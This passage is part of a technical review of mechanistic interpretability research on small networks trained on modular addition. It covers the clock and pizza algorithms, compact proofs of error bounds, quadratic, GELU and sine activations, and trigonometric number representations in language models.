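Yip and colleagues found that the same term can change a network's logits considerably. They trained constant-attention transformers, also with p = 59, and examined one in detail. It should have been a pizza network, but the pizza formula fitted its logits with an R² of only 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the clock formula. (R² is the fraction of variance explained.)

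They then split each ReLU into a linear half, z/2, and an absolute-value half, |z|/2. Using only the absolute-value half reversed the result, with an R² of 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock formula. The absolute-value half therefore behaves as Zhong and colleagues described, and adding the linear half moves the output towards the clock formula.

This is surprising, because the linear half should cancel when the phases are evenly spread. It does cancel for the neuron's main wave, but most neurons also receive a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. If the main wave has phase φ, this secondary wave has a phase of about 2φ + π. The output weight has phase 2φ, so the two phases match apart from the half-turn, which reverses the sign. The contribution survives the sum over neurons in three steps:

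1. The neuron receives −β(cos(2wa + 2φ) + cos(2wb + 2φ)) in addition to its main waves, where β is the relative size of the secondary wave.
2. The linear half passes on half of this, and the output weight multiplies it by cos(wc + 2φ).
3. Averaging over φ leaves −(β/4)(cos(w(2a−c)) + cos(w(2b−c))), which equals −(β/2)cos(w(a−b))cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the same formula as the accompanying circle's. Yip and colleagues also took the Fourier transform of the linear half's contribution to the logits and found that it consists mainly of waves of the form cos(w(2a−c)) and cos(w(2b−c)), as expected from step 3.

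The correction does not have to be large. If it is 0.37 times the size of the pizza term at every frequency, the expected R² values are 0.86 for the pizza formula and 0.985 for the clock, both very close to the measured values. The table shows how the height of the peak at the right answer depends on the angle between a and b with this correction.

| Angle between a and b | Pizza term | Correction | Total |
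|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| 60° | 0.87 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | +0.19 | 0.69 |
| 150° | 0.26 | +0.32 | 0.58 |
| 180° | 0.00 | +0.37 | 0.37 |

The correction evens out the peak by lowering it for close pairs and raising it for opposite ones. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues mistakenly square a negative coefficient and so conclude that part of the correction helps for every pair.

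A correction of this size needs a secondary wave only 0.16 times as large as the main one, which would account for about 2.4% of the variance of a neuron's pre-activation. That fits their finding that the main frequency explains more than 96% of this variance in most neurons. Fits of this kind call for caution, because a seemingly negligible part of the input can determine which formula describes the output.

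ReLU itself creates double-frequency waves, which make pizza logits depend on a − b. The secondary wave reaches the output with the opposite sign and cancels most of them. Such a small secondary wave is enough because the waves it cancels are also small.

Across 151 networks trained from different random starts, about 84% of neurons have their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency. Among these neurons, the phase relation holds with an R² above 0.9 for most combinations of network and frequency. The puzzling logit fits come from the one network that Yip and colleagues studied in detail, so it is less clear how closely the other networks resemble a clock network.

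Their result is consistent with the 99% pizza fits of Zhong and colleagues, who isolated one circle at a time and so removed the secondary waves. The two groups' networks may also differ. The network with a distance irrelevance of 0.17 still depended strongly on a − b with all its circles in place. Zhong and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If weight decay prunes the secondary waves, more of them should survive in Yip and colleagues' networks, but neither paper tests this.

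### One algorithm or two?

If networks learn two different algorithms for modular addition, that would matter beyond this task, because researchers hope that networks trained on the same data arrive at similar solutions, so that understanding one network helps with the next. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe the clock and pizza result as an influential counterexample to this hope and set out to restore it.

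McCracken and colleagues proposed that both kinds of network follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says that remainders for smaller moduli with no common factor determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

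A network can't split a prime modulus into smaller factors. But a neuron with frequency k responds to numbers close together on that frequency's circle, even if they are far apart in ordinary order. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency raises the scores of candidates close to the right answer on its own circle, and with a handful of frequencies combined, the right answer scores clearly highest.

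Their best evidence about the multiplication comes from replacing pre-activations. In transformers with constant or ordinary attention, they replaced the first-layer pre-activations with a fitted wave in *a* plus a fitted wave in *b*, and in deeper networks they also fitted the later layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a large range of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks for each setting. These replacements come before the ReLU, whereas Nanda and colleagues substituted polynomials after it. In a one-layer network, the ReLU therefore has to create every product, even if attention had originally supplied some. Small products from attention could still improve the loss without changing the accuracy, though.

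The evidence for the remainder theorem is more limited. With a composite modulus, 66, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, as the proposal predicts. The central theorem, that neurons activate only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, follows almost directly from the definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies it. A description this general can fit both clock and pizza networks even if they work differently, and they also allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can implement the same algorithm.

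The proposal also treats each neuron as having a single frequency, but McCracken and colleagues found secondary frequencies in narrower networks. These are the waves that can turn pizza logits into clock logits. McCracken and colleagues also extended the idea to other kinds of group, but did not test it or its predictions on the many groups between cyclic and permutation groups.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and claim that the Clock, defined as a circuit in which attention already outputs the waves of a + b, does not occur naturally. They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues released and examined the pre-activations at one of its frequencies. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc as in the pizza network. Attention had evidently output something close to a plain sum at that frequency.

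They also compared the phases of neurons across hundreds of networks, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.03 between networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of these and networks that concatenate the embeddings. But the same statistic between the two attention types was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their table, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They also report that under ordinary attention a few first-layer neurons do receive waves in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity.

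In both clock and pizza networks, the ReLU receives mostly plain waves and makes most of the products. These results are strong evidence against the idea that clock networks multiply in attention while pizza networks use the ReLU. The difference in logits that Zhong and colleagues measured remains, but it is a difference of degree, and phases and secondary waves can both change it.

Papers from 2026 still use the names Clock and Pizza. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds a multilingual version of the task on the ordinary transformer and describes its mechanism as the Clock, with the attention and MLP layers jointly applying the angle-addition identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* presents Clock and Pizza as different algorithms for the same task and also cites the proposal to unify them.

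## Bounding the layer's error from its weights

Researchers fitted the clock and pizza formulas for a network's logits by running networks on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues wanted to derive the pizza formula from the weights of a constant-attention network instead, and to prove how far the neurons' combined output can differ from it. By their standard, an explanation that relies on running every input shows no understanding of the layer.

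### Proofs as a measure of understanding

The standard comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers without an MLP to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and looked for ways to prove a minimum accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. They measure the proof's length by the program's running time.

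Two such proofs need no knowledge of the network. One returns zero, which is always valid but useless, and the other runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Knowing how the network works makes it possible to prove a useful bound with less computation. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it. Gross and colleagues show that if such a network answers certain simpler inputs correctly, each with at most three different numbers, it must also get the original input right. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

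| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also avoid looping over triples of numbers | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining errors | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. These worst cases can compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the resulting bound was trivial.

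*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found it. The method compares two explanations most clearly when one gives both a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee, because it is hard to rank a short proof with a weak guarantee against a long proof with a strong one.

### Neurons as rectangles

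Yip and colleagues applied this standard to a network with p = 59, 512 ReLU neurons and four key frequencies, k = 12, 18, 21 and 22. Since attention is constant, a neuron with phase φ receives a multiple of

cos(w(a−b)/2)cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron at this frequency, so the proof can leave out its size and restore it at the end. The rest of the method works as follows:

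1. Read each neuron's input phase φ, output phase and two wave amplitudes from the weights.
2. Sort the neurons of one frequency by φ, and treat each as a rectangle. Its width is proportional to the product of its two amplitudes, scaled so that all the widths add up to 2π.
3. Give each rectangle the height ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]cos(wc + 2φ), and place the rectangles side by side. Their total area is the cluster's contribution to the logit of c, up to a constant.
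4. Compare this area with the integral of the same function over all φ from −π to π.

Up to a constant factor, this integral is the average over equal phases worked out earlier, written as an area:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)cos(w(a+b−c))

If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the sign inside the ReLU flips. This is equivalent to shifting every φ by half a turn, which leaves cos(wc + 2φ) and the integral unchanged. Multiplying the integral by |cos(w(a−b)/2)| then gives the pizza formula.

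This approximation already works well for the five evenly spaced neurons that computed 3 + 5 modulo 7. The integral predicts a logit of 0.66 for the right answer and 0.41 for each of its neighbours, and the neurons give 0.66, 0.43 and 0.40.

In this account, each neuron still switches on for half of the phases in the integral. The new part is the description of what a whole cluster of these neurons adds up to. An earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, therefore goes a little far in presenting the account as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches.

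### From the slope to a bound

Yip and colleagues split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2 before bounding the error. The z/2 term integrates to zero, so a relative error would be meaningless for it. Its contribution to the logits can be computed without the integral, because it is the sum of one list of p numbers that depends on a and another that depends on b. A p × p table can store all of these lists.

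For the absolute-value half, the curve is |cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)|cos(wc + 2φ), leaving out the factor of ½, and its integral is (4/3)cos(w(a+b−c)). The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum differences over all the rectangles bounds the total error. The sum depends only on the widths and phases, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for every a, b and c.

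The rectangles' widths depend on the amplitudes, not on the gaps between phases, so a phase can lie off-centre in its rectangle or even outside it, which raises the bound. (The paper's formula swaps the cases for a phase inside and outside its rectangle, apparently by mistake.) Yip and colleagues lower the bound in two ways. The curve repeats every half turn, so they fold the circle in half, which halves the width of every rectangle. They also slide the whole row of rectangles to the position that gives the smallest bound.

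The last step accounts for imperfectly matched phases. The construction assumes that each neuron's output phase is exactly 2φ, which is nearly true in the trained network (R² is above 0.99 for frequency 12, the one plotted). Multiplying each neuron's mismatch by its width and summing the results gives a second error term.

To express the errors in relative terms, Yip and colleagues divide them by 0.85, the average size of the integral. Assuming that the absolute-value half contributes nothing would also give an average error of 0.85, so a bound is informative only if its ratio is below 1.

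| Frequency k | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error, from running all cases | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Part of the bound due to mismatched phases | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The split matters because without it, the same method gives an error bound of 0.55 at frequency 12. The integral's average size there is only 0.42, so the bound is uninformative. At the other three frequencies, the ratio of the bound to the integral's average size is between about 0.8 and 0.95.

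With the split, all four bounds are informative. The weights alone imply that this half of the layer produces something like the pizza formula, a claim that the polynomial fits of 2023 could not support.

The bound is still too loose to prove that the network adds correctly. If the four frequencies are equally strong and a = b, where the pizza score is highest, the right answer's logit is about 2.8 higher than the closest wrong answer's, on the scale of the integral. The proved error bounds for the four frequencies add up to about 1.9 for each logit, so the errors could change the difference between two logits by as much as 3.7, which is more than that 2.8 gap.

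Yip and colleagues note that the bound is also incomplete because it omits the linear half's error at the main frequency, the biases, the neurons' other inputs, and the path around the MLP. Some of these terms affect the logits noticeably, as the secondary frequencies do. Checking a description of the entire network in time linear in its number of parameters also remained future work.

### Why the integration is so accurate

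The proved bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors. Yip and colleagues say this is "because we don't completely understand numerical integration". They can see that areas where the rectangles are too dense often lie next to areas where they are too sparse, so the errors partly cancel, but they did not find an efficient way to include this cancellation in the proof.

Part of the gap between the bound and the true error arises because the slope argument adds up the differences between rectangle and curve as if they all had the same sign. Where the curve rises through the top of a rectangle, it is below the top on one side and above it on the other, so most of the error cancels. For five perfectly spaced neurons, the slope argument gives a relative bound of 2.3, although the real sum is off by only a few per cent. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, which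 implies about 116 neurons. Even if these were perfectly spaced and matched, the bound would be 0.10, twice the actual network's true error.

The actual phases are far from evenly spaced. The gaps between them have a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as large as their mean, which is about the same ratio as for random phases. But with 116 random phases and equal widths, the relative error would typically be around 0.26. The trained network's error is at most a fifth of that, so training must have adjusted something other than the spacing.

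A Fourier expansion of the curve suggests how the rectangles can give nearly the right area without being evenly spaced. Waves in 2φ and 4φ account for more than 99% of the variation of |cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)|cos(wc + 2φ) as a function of φ. The area is therefore nearly right whenever the sums of cos 2φ, sin 2φ, cos 4φ and sin 4φ, each weighted by the rectangles' widths, are all close to zero. Each frequency has only these four conditions, so a cluster of 116 neurons can meet them in many ways.

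The near-zero phase averages that He and colleagues measured in their ReLU network are some evidence that training does this. For neurons that square their inputs, they prove that cancelling the waves in 2φ and 4φ removes all the phase-dependent noise if the neurons have matched phases and equal strength. They note that this cancellation is a much weaker condition than uniform phases.

The same expansion would also give a tighter bound with a similar amount of computation. One can compute the weighted sums for 2φ, 4φ, 6φ and so on from the weights, and multiply each by the largest amplitude that the corresponding wave in the curve can have. Computing the first 64 sums takes about as many multiplications as the layer has input weights, and all the remaining waves together can add at most 0.04 to the relative error. The final bound would depend on the network's actual sums and on the phase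 mismatch. But the low true errors suggest that the largest terms are small, so the method of proof probably accounts for much of the gap.

### The check on 151 networks

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights and training examples. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. Of the 100 fully matching networks, 78 also had phases that matched with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency.

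The error calculations cover only these 100 networks, which have 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of these (82%), the true errors of both halves of the ReLU were below 0.1. For these 295, the median bound was 0.40, which is 0.47 times the naive bound of 0.85 that comes from assuming the half contributes nothing. This ratio is slightly better than the one for the main network's best frequency. Nearly all the bounds (99%) were below 0.85.

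This is good evidence that the integration account holds for more than one network, but the selection of networks favours the account. Yip and colleagues dropped a third of the networks, then kept only the combinations where brute force had shown the integration to be accurate. The median therefore describes how well the proof works when the account is true, and the account may need changes for the other networks. They also counted 54 of the 100 networks as having roughly uniform phases because the mean gap between phases exceeded the gaps' standard deviation. This is a weak test because the two are about equal for random phases.

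### Wider bounds since 2024

This proof does not cover the mainline model. With constant attention, each neuron has a single phase, so the neurons of one frequency can be ordered by phase. If a and b have separate phases, the neurons sample a two-dimensional region instead. A cluster of 116 neurons would then give only about 11 samples in each direction, and the slope argument would give a much weaker bound. Trainable attention adds a further difficulty because how strongly a neuron receives each input changes from pair to pair.

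Work since then has extended compact proofs to other tasks, but seems not to have tightened the bound for modular addition. The closest result, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), covers a whole network instead of part of a layer. The ReLU networks in that paper take two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn. The proof builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the lead of the right answer's logit over the others. By symmetry, this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so running the idealised network on one pair is enough. The proof then bounds how far the real logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this distance, the real network must be right.

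This method proves an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. It proves nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these don't follow the explanation. Wu and colleagues speculate that some of them replace an exact sum with the kind of numerical integration that Yip and colleagues describe.

Wu and colleagues argue that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a loose one is only weak evidence against it, since the looseness may come from the proof rather than the explanation. The same seems true of the numerical integration account. The true errors of 3% to 5% support it much more strongly than the bound of 0.70 counts against it.

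Theorems about constructed networks, such as those of Swaroop and Wang and colleagues on random phases, guarantee nothing about a particular trained network. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove that a ReLU network without biases that applies the same input weights to each of m numbers needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add them modulo p. For two numbers, this bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any number of neurons.

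People have to write compact proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to their wider use and outlines a way to generate the proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that decomposes a network's activations at several layers into one shared set of features. On a small language model that writes stories, the resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for the full model.

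The simplest version keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. This would work badly for modular addition if the features were the separate waves in a and b, because the two waves are equally strong and the product term exists only when the neuron receives both.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops such a method for networks with random weights. It describes trained networks as a key open challenge, because a method for them would probably need access to the training process to find the relevant structure. Researchers already know much of that structure for modular addition, including the frequencies and phase relations, so the task could be a good first test.

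## Quadratic, GELU and sine activations, and language models

It is hard to prove things about ReLU because its corner adds infinitely many smaller waves to every product. Many theorists therefore study networks whose neurons compute z², which adds only a few. Their results apply to ReLU only to the extent that the two functions multiply Fourier terms in the same way.

### Neurons that square their input

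Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights with which a two-layer quadratic network can add modulo p. Each neuron receives cos x + cos y, with random phases φ_a and φ_b, and squares it:

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½(cos 2x + cos 2y) + cos(x+y) + cos(x−y)

The output weights have matched phases, as in the ReLU networks. When the phases are independent, averaging over them leaves only ½cos(w(a+b−c)), and summing this wave over all frequencies gives a spike at the right answer. Unlike ReLU, squaring creates no linear terms that have to cancel.

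A random quadratic neuron adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit on average, with a standard deviation of 1.03. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.485, compared with 0.281 for ReLU, so a ReLU network built this way should need roughly three times as many neurons. Gromov found that the same weights work with ReLU at a larger width but didn't prove it, and Swaroop and Wang and colleagues later did.

The formula's success doesn't show that trained networks use it. Gromov claims "complete interpretability" for the trained networks, and the main evidence is that their output phases cluster tightly around φ_a + φ_b. But the formula also assumes independent phases, which the trained networks don't have. The dependence between phases helps them reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does. Their weights are also slightly less periodic than the formula's. Gromov did not test whether a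 trained network still works when its weights are replaced with fitted waves.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11 has weights "qualitatively similar" to an analytic solution. Its evidence is a measure of how concentrated each neuron's weights are on a few frequencies, and this measure ignores phases. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes Gromov's result more cautiously, as showing that a quadratic network could implement the algorithm in the limit of infinite width. That seems right for the formula, but the phase measurements also provide some evidence about trained networks.

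### Why training favours one frequency per neuron

Quadratic networks can also fit every pair with weights that mix many frequencies. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, use the margin to explain why training should avoid such solutions. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the pair where that lead is smallest. As regularisation becomes very weak, the weights that minimise the regularised loss approach the largest margin possible for their size.

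Suppose a neuron's two sets of input weights have amplitudes U_k and V_k at frequency k, and its output weights have amplitude R_k. Averaged over all pairs, the neuron's contribution to the right answer's lead over the wrong answers is proportional to

Σ_k U_k V_k R_k cos(φ_a + φ_b − φ_out)

where the phases are those at frequency k. The squared terms in the neuron's output each depend on one input and drop out of this average, so only the product term earns any margin.

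The formula also shows why a single frequency is best. If a neuron splits a fixed budget of squared weights evenly over n frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √n and each triple product by n^1.5. The sum of the n products is then 1/√n of what one frequency would give, or 71% for two frequencies. Matched phases are also best, because they make the cosine largest.

Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 4(p−1) neurons, every maximum-margin network consists of single-frequency neurons with matched phases and uses every frequency. For p = 113, this means at least 448 neurons. The mainline model has 512 but uses only five of its 56 frequencies, so the theorem doesn't fully describe it. The theorem applies to quadratic networks without attention, with weight size defined as the sum of the cubes of the neurons' norms. Ordinary weight decay uses the sum of their squares.

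In their experiments with p = 71, the strongest frequency holds almost 100% of the power in a quadratic neuron's input weights. For ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the figure is around 90%, which matches a wave combined with a third harmonic (a wave at three times its frequency) of one third its amplitude. The figure is 81% for a square wave, the shape Swaroop found in trained ReLU networks.

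### How a neuron finds its frequency

The margin argument describes where training should end up, but not how it gets there. He and colleagues study the training process in networks that use the same input weights for a and b. For their proofs, they assume quadratic neurons, very small starting weights and training on all p² pairs.

Under these conditions, neurons hardly affect each other early in training, and each frequency within a neuron grows separately. Let α and β be the input and output amplitudes at one frequency, and let D be the mismatch 2φ − φ_out. Then α grows at a rate of 2pαβ cos D and β at a rate of pα² cos D, while α²β sin D stays constant. So as the amplitudes grow, sin D shrinks and the phases align. If a neuron starts with equal amplitudes and a mismatch of 90 degrees, the mismatch falls to about 4 degrees by the time β doubles.

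Larger amplitudes also grow faster, so a frequency that starts slightly larger or better aligned outgrows the others. He and colleagues compare such a frequency to a winning lottery ticket. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability.

To study grokking, they trained separate networks on 75% of the pairs with weight decay. These networks first memorised the training pairs and also got about 70% of the test pairs right, but only because swapping a and b doesn't change the output of a network with shared weights. They failed on pairs they had not seen in either order. At this stage, a main frequency was already emerging in each neuron, along with noise at other frequencies that weight decay later removed.

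Quadratic networks are easier to analyse than to train. He and colleagues found that a few quadratic neurons with well-aligned starting phases often outgrew the rest and dominated the output. ReLU networks developed the expected waves consistently, but with some leakage into other frequencies. In the input weights, the leakage appears at odd multiples of the main frequency. (The formal statement assigns the odd-multiple rule to the output weights, which looks like a slip.)

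A short calculation shows where this leakage comes from. If a ReLU neuron's weights are perfect cosines with matched phases, the early update to its input weights is proportional to

cos x |sin x| ∝ cos x − 0.6cos 3x − …

The negative third harmonic flattens the wave's peaks, as in a square wave. The ReLU's switch could therefore partly explain why trained input weights are squarer than cosines.

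### A neuron that never aligns

Alignment is not guaranteed for every neuron. In August 2026, Memana answered no to an open question about a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full addition table without weight decay. The question was whether the neuron must almost surely end up with one frequency if it is active for at least one pair at the start.

The counterexample starts with a neuron that is active only for the pair (0, 0) and whose output weights favour wrong answers there. Training can reduce the loss by making the neuron less active, and the neuron switches off completely after a finite time. A ReLU neuron that is off for every input receives no further updates, so this neuron's weights keep the shape of a single spike. The spike's energy is spread evenly over all frequencies, so for p = 113 each frequency has only 1.8% of it.

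An appendix drafted by GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case in which the neuron stays active but memorises one entry of the table. It also extends the result to ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps and to some smooth activations that are exactly zero for negative inputs. The question remains open for activations without such a region, such as softplus and GELU.

Memana proves that this failure has a positive probability when the starting weights are Gaussian, which refutes the "almost surely". But the main construction needs exactly one active pair at the start, which has a probability below 10⁻⁶³ for p = 113. Neurons may also fail to align from more typical starting points, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often. The result is also not evidence against single-frequency neurons in networks that solve the task, because a lone neuron can't solve it.

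### Replacing the activation after training

He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in their trained network with other activation functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with every function in the table below that has a substantial even part, but the losses differed. The last column gives values calculated for an ideal network that uses every frequency equally. The false peaks in that column are the raised scores at c = 2a and c = 2b.

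| Activation after the swap | Loss | Height of false peaks relative to the true peak |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of z | 0.000 | 1/3 |
| z² | 0.000 | 1/2 |
| z⁴ | 0.000031 | 2/3 |
| z⁸ | 0.051 | 4/5 |
| e^z | 0.00065 | – |
| log(1 + e^(2z)) | 0.0012 | – |
| z³ | 3.891 | no true peak |
| z | 4.246 | no true peak |

With shared input weights, a neuron's input is a multiple of cos(w(a−b)/2)cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ). Raising it to an even power 2n and averaging over phases gives a score proportional to

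cos²ⁿ(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c))

Higher powers suppress this score more strongly when a and b are far apart on the circle. The sum of the scores over all frequencies has false peaks n/(n+1) times as high as the true one. The right answer therefore scores highest for every even power, but its margin shrinks as the power grows, which fits the order of the losses. The comparison is rough because the replacements also change the overall size of the logits. The networks with odd activations do worse than guessing, which gives a loss of 3.14 for p = 23.

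The functions e^z and log(1 + e^(2z)) are neither even nor odd. Their even parts are cosh z and log(2cosh z). Their odd parts cancel across neurons with well-spread phases, just as the linear half of ReLU does. This argument assumes that the neurons have no biases.

In another test, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons and restricted either the frequencies or the phases. With one frequency the loss was 1.64, with four it was 0.029, and with all 11 it was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Restricting the phases to less than a full circle had a less regular effect:

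| Range of phases | Average of the 2φ wave left over | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 0 to 0.8π | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 0 to 1.2π | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 to 1.6π | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 to 2π | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The middle column, calculated for evenly spread phases, explains why 1.2π works better than 1.6π. Performance depends on how well the waves in 2φ cancel, and they already cancel completely when φ covers half a circle.

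### GELU

The even part of GELU is z·erf(z/√2)/2, where erf is the error function. It is roughly quadratic near zero and nearly |z|/2 far from zero. At z = 0.5 it equals 0.096, compared with 0.100 for the quadratic approximation, and at z = 3 it equals 1.496, compared with 1.5 for |z|/2. So a GELU neuron multiplies like a quadratic neuron when its waves are small and like a ReLU neuron when they are large.

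With GELU in the ideal network above, the false peaks should be about half as high as the true one for very small waves and a third as high for very large ones. GELU was not among the functions He and colleagues swapped in, but there is no reason in the argument to expect it to fail.

GELU's dependence on scale may explain why Gromov found that GELU with the constructed weights reaches 100% accuracy only at very large width. The standard version of Gromov's network divides the inputs to the neurons by √(2p). If the GELU test kept this scaling, the waves had an amplitude of only about 0.07 for p = 97. The linear terms would then be much larger than the product term, and averaging them out would take nearly 50 times as many neurons as with ReLU. A trained network can avoid this by learning larger input weights.

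Few researchers have looked inside trained GELU networks for this task. Nanda and Lieberum's 256-neuron MLP from 2022 learned the same algorithm with either ReLU or GELU. Its neurons form clusters of three to seven, about the size one would expect if 56 frequencies shared 256 neurons. Zhong and colleagues' GELU networks provide less direct evidence, because they compared logits and gradients rather than the terms that each neuron creates.

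Huang and Li trained one-layer transformers with GELU, ReLU and sine activations to add three numbers modulo 97. The sine network needed far fewer training examples to reach high accuracy. Huang and Li compared only accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether the GELU and ReLU networks multiplied waves in the same way. The main evidence that trained GELU neurons multiply waves as ReLU neurons do is therefore the mathematics and one brief report from 2022.

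### Sine

Sine is an odd function, yet Huang and Li prove that two sine neurons are enough for modular addition. The neurons don't receive waves. Their input weights are plain angles, 2πa/p and 2πb/p, so the first neuron computes

sin(2π(a+b)/p) = sin(2πa/p)cos(2πb/p) + cos(2πa/p)sin(2πb/p)

The second neuron adds a quarter turn to the total and so computes the cosine. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the outputs are 0.7818 and 0.6235, the same values that the Clock algorithm computes from four products. The output weights then score each candidate c by cos(2π(a+b−c)/p).

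Each sine neuron's output contains only product terms, with no single-input waves or difference terms. This shows that the even-part rule applies only to neurons that receive waves. When a neuron receives angles, the activation must produce both the waves and the products, as sine does. However, the network uses only one frequency, so for large p the correct answer scores only slightly higher than neighbouring answers unless the output weights are very large.

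With a bias, the same two neurons can add any number of inputs. Huang and Li trained wider sine networks on sums of up to 19 numbers. With enough data, these networks remained almost perfect on sums of several hundred numbers, while ReLU networks fell to chance. A ReLU network without biases gives the same answer for 1 + 1 as for 1 + 1 + 1, because scaling up its input scales all its logits equally.

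For two inputs, Huang and Li also construct a ReLU network that multiplies by a different route from the trained ones. It approximates squares and uses the identity

cos(A+B) = ½[(cos A + cos B)² − (sin A + sin B)² − (cos 2A + cos 2B)]

along with a similar one for the sine. Eight ReLU neurons with different switching points follow the curve z² between −1 and 1 to within 1/49. Four such squares and four neurons for the double-frequency waves make 36 neurons per frequency, and the construction uses p frequencies, counting mirror images separately. For p = 113 this takes 4,068 neurons and guarantees the right answer a lead of about 58, where exact squares would give 113.

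Huang and Li liken this construction to the Pizza because both start from the sums of the two inputs' waves. But it is far less efficient than a trained network. Pearce and colleagues' five-neuron network, for example, does not need to approximate a square. Huang and Li also note that trained ReLU networks achieve much larger margins with fewer neurons.

### Addition in language models

Pretrained language models also represent numbers with waves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B do ordinary addition. Parts of this task are modular. For example, finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10.

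"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it studied represent a number by a linear term plus waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together trace a helix. It proposes that attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last token, and MLP layers combine them into a helix for a + b, as in the Clock algorithm. The evidence comes from replacing internal values with fitted helices and measuring the effect on the models' answers.

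Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the pre-activations of influential neurons with waves in a, b and a + b. The fits show that the neurons work with the right waves, but any wave in a + b already present in the pre-activations must come from an earlier step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the angle-addition identities but could not isolate this computation, so the product step remained unidentified in these models.

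It is also unclear which layers do the modular part. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, attribute it mainly to attention and the approximate size of the answer mainly to the MLPs. They studied a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, and other models may divide the work differently, much as attention's share of the work may differ between small networks.

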